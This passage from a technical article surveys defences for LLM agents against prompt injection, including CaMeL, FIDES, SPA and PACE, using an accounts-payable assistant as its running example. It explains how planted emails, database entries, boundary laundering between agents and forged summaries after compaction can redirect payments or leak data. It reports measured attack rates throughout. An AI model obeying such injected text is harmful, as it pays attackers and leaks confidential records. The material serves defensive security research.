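That last rule means more work for the clerk, but relying on an old approval after a failed payment is risky because the money may already have gone if the bank's reply was lost. The payment code should give each invoice one permanent reference number and check with the bank whether that reference has already been paid before sending the payment again.

The company should also limit the number of attempts. Unlimited retries make it more likely that hostile text will get through a gap in the rules, and they can wear down the person who answers the "ask" cases. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, repeated requests eventually got severe actions past a human reviewer when no monitor screened the requests first. For example, after two refusals the code could stop accepting calls for that invoice and put it in the clerk's queue, with the original email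 and both rejected calls attached.

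## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted content

The payment rules check each call after the model has read the stranger's email and chosen the call, so the email can still steer the model towards actions the rules allow. In other designs, the model chooses its actions before it sees any email, and ordinary code prevents it from changing them later.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle behind these designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe to pass on, so it can't include anything like a link that leaks data when opened. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to meet this standard reliably. They recommend building agents for specific applications and giving up some abilities in exchange for protection.

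### Six patterns

Their paper describes six ways to build such an agent.

| Pattern | What the agent does | What it prevents | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions, without seeing the results | Tool results influencing the model | Select the wrong action, if it is in the request |
| Plan then execute | Carries out a list of tool calls written in advance | Extra tool calls | Change the arguments, such as the body of an email |
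| Map-reduce | Gives each document to a separate model without tools, then combines the short answers | One document affecting how the agent handles another | Misdescribe its own document |
| Dual model | Plans with one model and reads with another, passing values by name | Hostile text reaching the planner | Supply false values |
| Code then execute | Writes a whole program in advance, with loops and conditions | Extra steps in the program | Supply false values, including ones that decide which branch runs |
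| Context minimisation | Drops the user's request before writing the answer | Text in the request altering the answer | Alter the search that produced the answer |

Only the action selector keeps strictly to the principle, and an accounts assistant built that way could not read an invoice. The plan-then-execute pattern is much looser. In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The plan fixes two calls, one to read the calendar and one to write to the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the message says. Similarly, an agent that has committed to only finding and moving files might still move confidential ones to a public drive.

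Researchers distinguish control flow, meaning which actions run and in what order, from data flow, meaning the values passed into those actions. A plan made in advance protects only the control flow, so the values need separate protection.

The reader and payer described earlier are close to map-reduce, because the reader has no powerful tools and returns only digits. Map-reduce would also start a fresh reader for each email. Otherwise, a single reader could open both of the week's emails in one session, and the stranger's note could change what the reader writes on Harlow Paper's form.

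Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the clerk's own request, such as a paragraph pasted from a supplier's email. The other patterns mostly rely on the request being trustworthy, which is one reason Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise combining several.

### The dual-model pattern on the accounts assistant

Willison (2025) explains the dual-model pattern, which he first proposed in 2023, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. One model, the planner, can call tools but never sees untrusted content, while a second, quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, passes values between them.

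Suppose the clerk again asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices, and the inbox holds Harlow Paper's bill and the stranger's email.

1. The planner calls `read_mail`. The orchestrator stores the messages as `$MAIL1` and `$MAIL2`, and tells the planner only that there are two.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to find the supplier number, the invoice number and the total in `$MAIL1`.
3. The quarantined model reads the bill and returns three values. The orchestrator checks that each is a number and stores them as `$SUPPLIER1`, `$INVOICE1` and `$TOTAL1`.
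4. The planner calls `look_up_supplier` with `$SUPPLIER1`, and the orchestrator stores the account from the register as `$ACCOUNT1`.
5. The planner calls `pay_invoice($INVOICE1, $TOTAL1, $ACCOUNT1)`.
6. The orchestrator replaces the names with their values and sends the payment code an ordinary request to pay £1,840.

The planner has arranged a payment without seeing the amount. This works like the parameterised queries that solved SQL injection, except that the agent still has to read the invoice. The dual-model pattern gives that job to a separate model that can't act on what it reads.

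The planner then repeats the steps for `$MAIL2`. The quarantined model may follow the stranger's note, but it can only return three false numbers, which must still pass the checks against the register and the rule on open orders. The note's instruction to send the register to an outside auditor never reaches a model that can send mail.

Unlike the split between reader and payer, this design can pass on free text. The payer read the forms itself, so the forms could safely contain only digits. The planner never sees the values, so it can show the clerk a supplier's question, or send the supplier a reply drafted by the quarantined model. The draft is still untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injected quarantined model can hide confidential data in a reply using invisible characters. The company can limit this risk by giving the model only Harlow Paper's records when it drafts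 a reply to Harlow Paper.

The dual-model pattern fails when an important argument comes from the email. If the planner had also used the quarantined model to extract the bank account, the orchestrator would have put the stranger's account into the payment. Willison learned of this flaw from Google DeepMind's paper on CaMeL. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. Anyone who can edit the notes can change the address, and the assistant will send the document to the new one while still following its plan.

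### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", adds checks on the values. Its planner turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For the accounts assistant, the program might look like this:

```
for message in read_mail(since="Monday"):
    bill = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Find the supplier, invoice number and total", message)
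    supplier = look_up_supplier(bill.supplier)
    pay_invoice(bill.invoice, bill.total, supplier.account)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one step at a time and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although Hardy used that word for tokens that grant access. When the program derives one value from another, the new value inherits the tags, so `bill.total`, which came from an email, counts as untrusted.

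Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the arguments and their tags. In Willison's example, if the recipient's address is known and trusted, the policy lets the program send mail without asking the user. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask first. If the meeting notes supplied an unfamiliar address, the interpreter would ask the user before the program sent Bob's document.

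CaMeL also improves privacy. The company that provides the planner sees the clerk's request but none of the mail, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

The policies are harder to get right than the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has an automatic way to derive them, so someone who knows the work has to write them by hand. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden, and Willison admits that after two decades in application security he still has trouble thinking through such policies. But in reruns of CaMeL for *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), some injections succeeded when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

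### How much work the agent still gets done

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CaMeL, reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Others have found larger losses. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which reran three of AgentDojo's four settings, CaMeL cut the share of tasks completed from 77.2% to 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 63.2% to 28.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also cut the success rate of standard attacks on the Gemini agent from 50.4% to 0.3%. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. This result may understate what CaMeL can do, because the test used an adapted version of its code and was meant to compare it with a rival defence.

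One reason for the losses is that the planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can call `read_mail` and find the date in the result, but CaMeL's planner has to know in advance which part will be the date. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, therefore added a full description of what each tool returns, as the original CaMeL tests had done. Most of the remaining failures were on tasks where the agent had to read something before it was clear that another step was needed.

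Stronger models write better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Planning in advance can also help an agent do its job. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a web agent called Baya that writes a complete program, tests it against simulated responses, and only then runs it on the live website. They compared Baya on 581 tasks, such as managing a shop or posting on a forum, with agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

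| Agent | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Step by step, with Baya's website functions and a browser | 66.7% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Step by step, with a browser only | 55.1% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |

The advantage depended on the model. Baya led the better of the two step-by-step agents by 22.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 2.4 points with GPT-5.6 Luna. It also depended on the researchers writing and documenting a set of functions for each website by hand before Baya could plan anything. The forum's own programming interface covered only a third of its tasks. Somebody would have to update the handwritten functions whenever a site changed.

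No attack changed Baya's actions on WASP, a set of prompt injection tests for web agents. Attacks altered the behaviour of the step-by-step agents 16.2% of the time when those agents had Baya's functions and 25.5% of the time when they didn't, but hardly any achieved their final goal, even against the undefended agents. The highest rate of achieving that goal, for any combination of agent, model and website, was 5.6%. Baya's protection also reduced the number of ordinary tasks it completed. On the forum, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1% of the users' tasks, while the step-by-step agent with the same functions completed 91.7% and also resisted every attack.

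The extra time and money matter less for the accounts assistant, because the clerk makes the same request every week. Chow and colleagues suggest saving programs for common tasks and reusing them. A programmer could review the invoice program once, and the company could then run it every Friday without a planner. The language model would then only read invoices, so the assistant would be close to ordinary accounting software.

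### Repairing a plan that fails

Plans often fail on the first run, and the planner needs to know why to fix them. This feedback can expose the planner to the untrusted text that the design was meant to keep from it. Suppose the stranger writes a sentence where the invoice number should be, and the payment code returns a "not found" error that quotes the sentence in full. The planner will read that sentence if the orchestrator forwards the error.

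Baya's planner therefore receives only error messages that the trusted website functions generate, such as a report that a search field doesn't exist. These messages must not repeat anything from the website or from the values the program was handling. Baya can revise a program up to three times. The accounts assistant should follow the same rule, so its error message should be "invoice number not found", without the number itself.

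Even a fixed message reveals to the planner that a particular check failed. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a criticism by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's retry loop leaks a little information this way with each attempt. They avoided the problem by not retrying, which is safer but leaves more tasks unfinished.

### Planning for screens the planner can't see

Planning in advance is much harder for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. A supplier's website might open on a login page, an error or a cookie banner, and the planner has to prepare for each without seeing any of them.

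Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this kind of agent. At each stage of the plan, a vision model describes the screen, a second query checks whether the description matches what the plan expected, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. About half of a typical plan was fallbacks not used on any given run.

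The researchers say that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is based on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do. The planned version completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 on the first. The undefended agent was also limited to 15 steps, which lowered its score from a published 58.1% to 37.7%. Counting the best of five attempts assumes that something can tell which one succeeded and that the failed ones did no harm, which isn't a safe assumption for an agent that pays invoices.

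Making one plan in advance used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version based on FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time while hiding untrusted values from the planner. This version used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step. On a set of 60 tasks, the two versions did about equally well over five attempts, but the one that planned in advance did better on the first.

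Neither version had policies to check the values, because a click at a pair of screen coordinates has no fixed meaning on which to base a rule. A fake button can therefore still make the agent follow the wrong branch of the plan. A call to `pay_invoice` is easier to protect because its arguments specify what it will do.

### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with one giving instructions to the rest. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a group of agents can be insecure even when each agent is secure on its own.

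In their example, a user asks for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all job applicants. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent, which can send both chat messages and email. All three agents run CaMeL. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator treat the planted text as data, and neither changes its plan. But the coordinator then sends the notification agent the instruction "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary. The notification agent takes its instructions from the coordinator, so its planner treats the whole message as a trusted request and writes a program that messages Julie and emails the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats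 as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to another. They also prove, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, that any hierarchy of two or more such agents with even one untrusted source has this weakness for some requests.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each instruction into two parts. The first is a message that the receiving planner reads, which must not depend on any tool's output. The second holds everything else as named variables that the planner can use but not see. The interpreter enforces the split, so a coordinator can't send a message with the summary pasted into it.

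Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which specialised agents share the work, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 36.1%, 0.5% and zero, whereas GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The attacks weren't adapted to the model, so GPT-5.5's result doesn't show that it could do without the protection. On the industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced performance by an average of 3.2 percentage points more than CaMeL did.

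Peters-Gill and colleagues also noticed a failure that can happen without an attacker. When an agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested, it sometimes returned data for a nearby one. The coordinator, which had written its program in advance, carried on with the wrong data. An accounts coordinator could ask a mail agent for this week's invoices, receive last week's, and try to pay them again. Its program should therefore check the date on each invoice instead of assuming that the mail agent returned the right ones.

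### Tasks where the email has to decide

None of these designs can safely carry out a request like "do what this email asks", because the planner can't know which steps to include without reading the email. Chow and colleagues divide tasks into those that ordinary code can finish once the plan exists, those that also need a model to interpret some text, and those whose steps have to come from untrusted content. They tested Baya on a set of web tasks called WebArena, and they cite an earlier analysis that put 81% of WebArena's tasks in the first group, 19% in the second and none in the third. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data.

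*AgentDyn* gives the opposite impression. Its 60 tasks all require the agent to change its plan and to follow a helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 53% of the tasks and let 38% of attacks succeed. DRIFT, a defence that starts with a plan but can approve changes to it along the way, completed 30% and let 0.8% of attacks succeed. The agents had instructions to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so an agent that stopped to ask would have failed.

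The designers of a test choose its tasks, so a company can't tell from either result how many of its own requests would work. It could find out by counting how many of last month's requests to its accounts department could have been planned without opening the mail. Paying the week's invoices would count, but dealing with a supplier's complaint often would not.

When a request can't be planned fully, the plan can include a fixed set of branches. For example, the quarantined model decides whether an email asks for a copy of a payment record, a correction to a postal address or something else. The program sends the payment record to the supplier's registered address and passes the other two kinds of request to the clerk. A hostile email can influence which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

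A fixed list of actions protects the company only if every action on it is acceptable. In one of the reruns by Garby and colleagues, the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with an entry for every tool, so that the program could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. The planner never saw the file and the program never changed, but the file's contents still determined the actions. With policy checks off, the attack succeeded. A company that reviews an agent's programs should look for this loop, and more generally for any place where the contents of an email can determine both the tool and its arguments.

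Chow and colleagues propose that when a program meets something it can't handle, the agent should return to the user, explain the problem and wait for a new request, so that the new instruction comes from a trusted person. But if the clerk types "yes, do what they want", the planner still has to read the email to know what to do. A useful reply would name the action, such as "send Harlow Paper a copy of its March payment record", which the planner can turn into a program without reading the email.

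### How far these designs have reached products

Google has put part of this idea into Chrome. It acknowledges that Chrome's main planning model is inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection because the model still uses web page content to choose its next action. Chrome adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, whose design draws partly on the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a description of each proposed action and can veto actions that don't fit the user's goal.

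Chrome thus isolates the critic, the model that checks actions, while the model that chooses them still reads untrusted content. Text injected into a page can reach the critic only if an action's description includes words the attacker chose. But the critic is also a language model and can misjudge an action, so it offers less certainty than a program fixed in advance.

Google may have had little choice, because a browser agent has to work on websites that nobody has prepared for it. Chow and colleagues accept that step-by-step agents remain the better option for sites that change often, open-ended exploration, and tasks that involve many sites. The accounts assistant has four tools and a weekly routine, so it is much better suited to planning in advance. A company buying such an assistant can ask the vendor whether the model that chooses the actions ever reads the text of an email. If it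 does, the assistant lacks the protection described here, even if the vendor says CaMeL inspired it.

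## Tracking where each piece of data came from

A plan fixed in advance determines which tools run, but values from an email can still end up in those tools' arguments. CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older method whose mathematics Dorothy Denning set out in 1976. Code labels each piece of data, works out labels for anything derived from it, and checks the labels before a tool runs.

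### Two labels and two checks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

When an agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. For data labelled (*i*₁, *R*₁) and (*i*₂, *R*₂), the combined label is

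(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂),

where T ⊔ T = T and any combination that includes U gives U. The symbol ⊔ is called the join. The labels form an order in which trusted is below untrusted, and a large set of readers is below any smaller set it contains. The join is the lowest label that is at least as high as both inputs, so data can gain restrictions as it moves through the agent but can't lose them.

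Code then makes two checks before a tool call runs.

1. A consequential call, such as a payment, needs trusted inputs. The model must have chosen the call in a trusted context, and every argument that matters must be trusted.
2. A message may go only to permitted readers. If the data has readers *R* and the message has recipients *C*, then *C* must be a subset of *R*.

The second check limits who can receive what, but an injection can still cause the assistant to send a message. In a follow-up paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a message goes through if it passes either check. A clerk can then have the assistant send a confidential figure to a supplier, as long as the assistant has read nothing untrusted when it decides to send it.

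### The accounts assistant with labels

Suppose the assistant can also read the company's ledger. Harlow Paper emails its bill for £1,840 and asks whether the company will order more next year. The assistant opens the email, finds a ledger entry with the planned budget, and drafts a reply that uses both.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | Trusted | Anyone |
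| Harlow Paper's email | Untrusted | Clerk, Harlow Paper |
| Ledger entry | Trusted | Clerk, finance director |
| Draft reply | Untrusted | Clerk |

The code refuses to send the draft reply to Harlow Paper because the reply is untrusted and Harlow Paper isn't one of its permitted readers. If the assistant had written the reply before opening the ledger, Harlow Paper would have been a permitted reader and the reply could have been sent.

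Next the assistant tries to pay the £1,840. The code blocks this too, because the model chose the payment after reading an untrusted email. Harlow Paper's bill is genuine, but the labels record only where data came from, not whether it is true, so the same check blocks both this bill and the stranger's demand for £9,600.

### Why labels spread

A language model draws on everything in its context, and nobody can reliably say which passages influenced a given output, so the safe assumption is that everything it writes depends on everything it has read. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a "current label" for the whole session that becomes more restrictive with each new piece of data. After the assistant reads one email, every later call is untrusted, including a payment that the clerk asks for separately. The set of people allowed to read the assistant's output also shrinks. Once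 it has read emails from two suppliers, only the clerk may read what it writes, so it can't reply to either supplier.

Finer labels help somewhat. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labelling each message in the context separately, since the boundaries between messages already exist. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone, so that it takes only their labels. But if the email did influence the response, it is still untrusted.

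### How FIDES keeps the planner's label low

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, hides data that would raise the planner's label. When a tool returns a result, code compares each field's label with the planner's current label. It stores the fields that would raise it in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The planner sees the other fields directly. In the accounts inbox, the planner might see the arrival time, which the company's own mail server recorded, but not the subject or body.

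As in the dual-model pattern, the planner can pass a variable's name to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. FIDES also lets the planner read the contents itself, but the planner then takes on the higher label, which restricts what it may do afterwards. Each argument keeps its own label, so the company could require a trusted account number in `pay_invoice` while accepting an untrusted payment reference.

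For some tasks, the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a bill. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list of options. The answer is still untrusted, but its label records its type, and a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject free text. A yes or no carries one bit of information and a choice among five options carries about 2.3 bits, both too little to hold an instruction.

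The amount of information is a poor guide to possible damage, though. An eight-digit account number carries less than 27 bits, but it is all a thief needs. The accounts assistant can safely use restricted answers to decide which emails to process, but not where to send money.

*Language-Based Agent Control* describes a less restrictive variant, in which a second agent reads the untrusted text and returns a sealed value. Unlike a quarantined model, this agent may use tools, because its own raised label limits what it can do with them.

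### What FIDES guarantees and how it performed

Costa and colleagues prove that the label checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. If the sequence of tool calls that the agent made were run on two versions of the company's data that differ only in secrets, the results would look the same to an outsider. The secrets therefore can't flow directly into anything the outsider sees, but an outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent chose. A guarantee that also covered those choices would forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read a secret.

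The proof assumes that the labels and policies are correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* also argues that neither FIDES nor CaMeL offers a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. Hiding data therefore stopped most attacks, but the planner could still open a variable and follow instructions it found there. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against the full system. Costa and colleagues excluded these after inspecting them by hand, for reasons such as the policy having blocked the call or the attack having changed only some text. Changed text may still matter to a company that relies on the agent's summaries.

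The checks had a high price in completed tasks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |

FIDES did better than the ordinary agent with checks in every area except travel. Label spread did little harm in the travel tasks because many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks was 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1.

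Two details of the test limit how far its results apply to real deployments. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company doesn't have a list of the fields that attacks will use. They also left out the restricted answers, because most of the tasks didn't need them.

Microsoft has since added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, so a company can now use these labels without writing its own system. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) announced the release in May.

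### Endorsement

Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent. The accounts assistant has a less obvious version of this problem. It takes a supplier number from an email and looks up the account in the register. The join rule makes the account untrusted even though the register is trusted, because whoever wrote the email chose which account the assistant looked up. Applied strictly, the rule prevents the assistant from ever paying an emailed bill.

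Endorsement relaxes the restrictions on untrusted data through a deliberate decision to treat particular data as trusted for one purpose. Declassification is the counterpart for secrets, a decision to release particular confidential data.

Ordinary code can endorse data by applying a fixed check. For example, if the account matches the register and the amount matches an open order, as the company's payment rule requires, the code can endorse both for that one payment.

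An endorsement is only as reliable as the check behind it. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector passes it, but they warn against weakening the guarantee this way. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues usually got past such detectors, so an attacker could often get a hostile email endorsed.

A person can also endorse data. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and can ask the user to endorse a variable before opening it. In their example, a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a consequential call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten. Otherwise the user must approve each call separately.

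It is quicker for the clerk to endorse the stranger's whole email at once, but the false note below the total would then become trusted too. The assistant should therefore ask the clerk to endorse single fields, such as the amount. Prudentia has no equivalent button for declassification, because whether it is right to share a secret depends heavily on the situation. Its designers prefer to ask the user about each message that would release a secret.

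*The LLMbda Calculus* advises reviewers to look most closely at where a system relaxes its guarantee. For the accounts assistant, reviewers would need a list of every endorsement and the check it relies on.

### Labels that last beyond one request

Many agents keep notes between requests. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a company, Acme, and remember the details. An attacker has put a false account number and a malicious instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." If the agent saved the details without their labels, the invoice's untrusted text enters Tuesday's session as the agent's own notes.

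*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that systems in the style of CaMeL and FIDES treat memory as clean, so they don't mark anything retrieved from it as untrusted. It proposes storing each item's origin with the item. Content from an untrusted source then stays untrusted even when the agent summarises it or a trusted tool repeats it, and only two independent trusted parties can raise its status. Some other defences accept a value once it appears in two stored items, so a stranger could get a false value accepted by sending two emails.

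SPA combines stored labels with planning in advance. For each request, the planner writes one complete plan before any tool runs. Code follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step would break a policy. When a plan runs, SPA saves each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description written by the planner. Later planners receive only the descriptions. On Tuesday, the planner can use the description of Acme's stored invoice to write a step that retrieves it. That step loads the value only when the plan runs, with Monday's label still attached.

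SPA also tracks decisions. If a plan says "if the email mentions a discount, send a message", an outsider influences whether the message goes out. SPA therefore treats every step inside that branch as untrusted, even if all of the step's arguments are trusted.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on their own version of AgentDojo, which splits each task into two to five requests.

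| Test | Attack success without label checks | With label checks | Tasks completed without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo. The label checks stopped the last four successful attacks out of 949, but lowered utility by 24 points. AgentDojo still counted two attacks (0.2%) as successful, which seems to be a scoring error because SPA had rejected the plans. With the checks on, later plans retrieved an earlier result 89.9% of the time when it was in storage.

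The results provide little evidence about attacks that are stored in memory and take effect later. The attack success rate was only 0.6% even when the researchers deliberately showed stored values to later planners, but they acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks barely test this route.

SPA in its present form would not suit the accounts assistant. It requires one level of trust for each tool and rejects a call if any argument falls below that level. The amount on Harlow Paper's bill comes from an email, so SPA would refuse the payment even if the account number were trusted. If the company lowered the requirement for `pay_invoice`, SPA would accept the amount, but it would also accept a stranger's account number. Girrens and Wang suggest that future versions could set a separate requirement for each argument and endorse data after an explicit check.

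### When a long conversation is summarised

A model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a conversation nears the limit, the surrounding program has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Under the join rule, a summary of the clerk's requests and some suppliers' emails is untrusted.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as a user message at all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded. Any defence that uses the user's latest message to decide what the agent may do will then use the summary instead.

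Progent is such a defence, because it has a model write rules from the user's request. Fei and colleagues had it write new rules for each request, since the agent finished only 7 of 60 second tasks under the rules from the first request, compared with 41 of 60 under new rules. They then tested Progent on a rent payment.

1. The user states the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
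2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, gives a different account number as a plain fact.
3. The program compacts the conversation.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

When GPT-4o wrote the rules from the summary, the rules allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 wrote them, they allowed it in 59% of cases. Rules written from the user's own messages never allowed it.

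Better summaries would help against only some attacks. Two newer models flagged the attacker's details in 219 of 220 summaries when the attack was an instruction, but rarely when it was a bare account number. Fei and colleagues prove that this gap is unavoidable for a system that sees only text. Let *p*_L be the probability that the system accepts an account number when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker did. Then

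*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. If a forged notice is a perfect imitation, the system must accept it as often as it accepts real ones. To do better, it needs information about who wrote the text, which a label provides.

In the researchers' remedy, the agent reads the summary after compaction, while the rule-writing model receives the user's original messages. Code attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives, using a key that the agent can't read. At compaction, code copies the tagged messages word for word and signs the complete, ordered list. If a message is missing, altered or repeated, the rules allow nothing. An attacker therefore can't replay an old request or drop a later message that cancelled it.

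Without this gate, 7 of 40 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 9 of the users' tasks. With it, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 13 tasks, or 19 if the summary also arrived as a tool result instead of a user message. Moving the summary without adding the gate did almost as well in this test as making both changes, with no successful attacks and 18 completed tasks. But moving the summary alone hides the user's earlier messages from the rule-writing model. In the rent example, the resulting rules never restricted the recipient.

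In October 2026, OpenAI changed the component that reviews Codex's actions so that it attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues built a simple filter on the same principle. The filter matched their gate within a single process but accepted forged messages that passed through a file the agent could write to.

The accounts assistant's payment rule reads the supplier register, which a summary of the conversation can't change. But a summary could misstate what the clerk has endorsed if the only record of that is in the conversation. One Codex user reported a summary that presented the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation, with no attacker involved. A payment the assistant had planned could be recorded as endorsed in the same way, so the company should keep the record of endorsements in a separate store that the agent can't edit. The gate also treats text that the clerk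 pastes into a request as the clerk's own.

### Checking the origin of each argument

Another way to limit label spread is to trace individual arguments when the agent calls a tool. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each argument with the values the agent has handled so far to find out whether it came from the user, an email or another tool. It then looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect, and separately checks whether the user's request authorised the effect.

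In AgentDojo tests with the open model Qwen-3.8-27B, PACE cut the success rate of the most effective group of attacks from 48.0% to zero, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 62.6% to 59.7%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8.1%. Li and colleagues also ran parts of the system separately on a smaller set of AgentDojo cases, again with Qwen.

| Checks in use | Attack success | Tasks completed |
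|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Origin only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Authority only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Full system | 0.0% | 67.2% |

The origin check alone made the agent nearly useless, as spreading labels do, because most useful actions depend on something the agent has read. The authority check stopped the same attacks and still let the agent do most of its work. On a test of personal assistants, the origin check reduced attack success only from 41.4% to 31.0%, while the authority check reduced it to zero.

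PACE is useful because its authority check can overrule its origin check. The proof about data paths covers a stricter version that keeps every block, but Li and colleagues didn't test that version. Their comparisons with rival systems also need care. On a set of web tasks, more attacks succeeded with their adaptation of FIDES than with no defence for each of three models, which suggests that its labels or policies didn't suit the test.

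These results support using the rule on registered accounts and open orders as the accounts assistant's main control. Origin labels are more useful for decisions that rule doesn't cover, such as which confidential figures may go into an email.

### Missing labels and hidden origins

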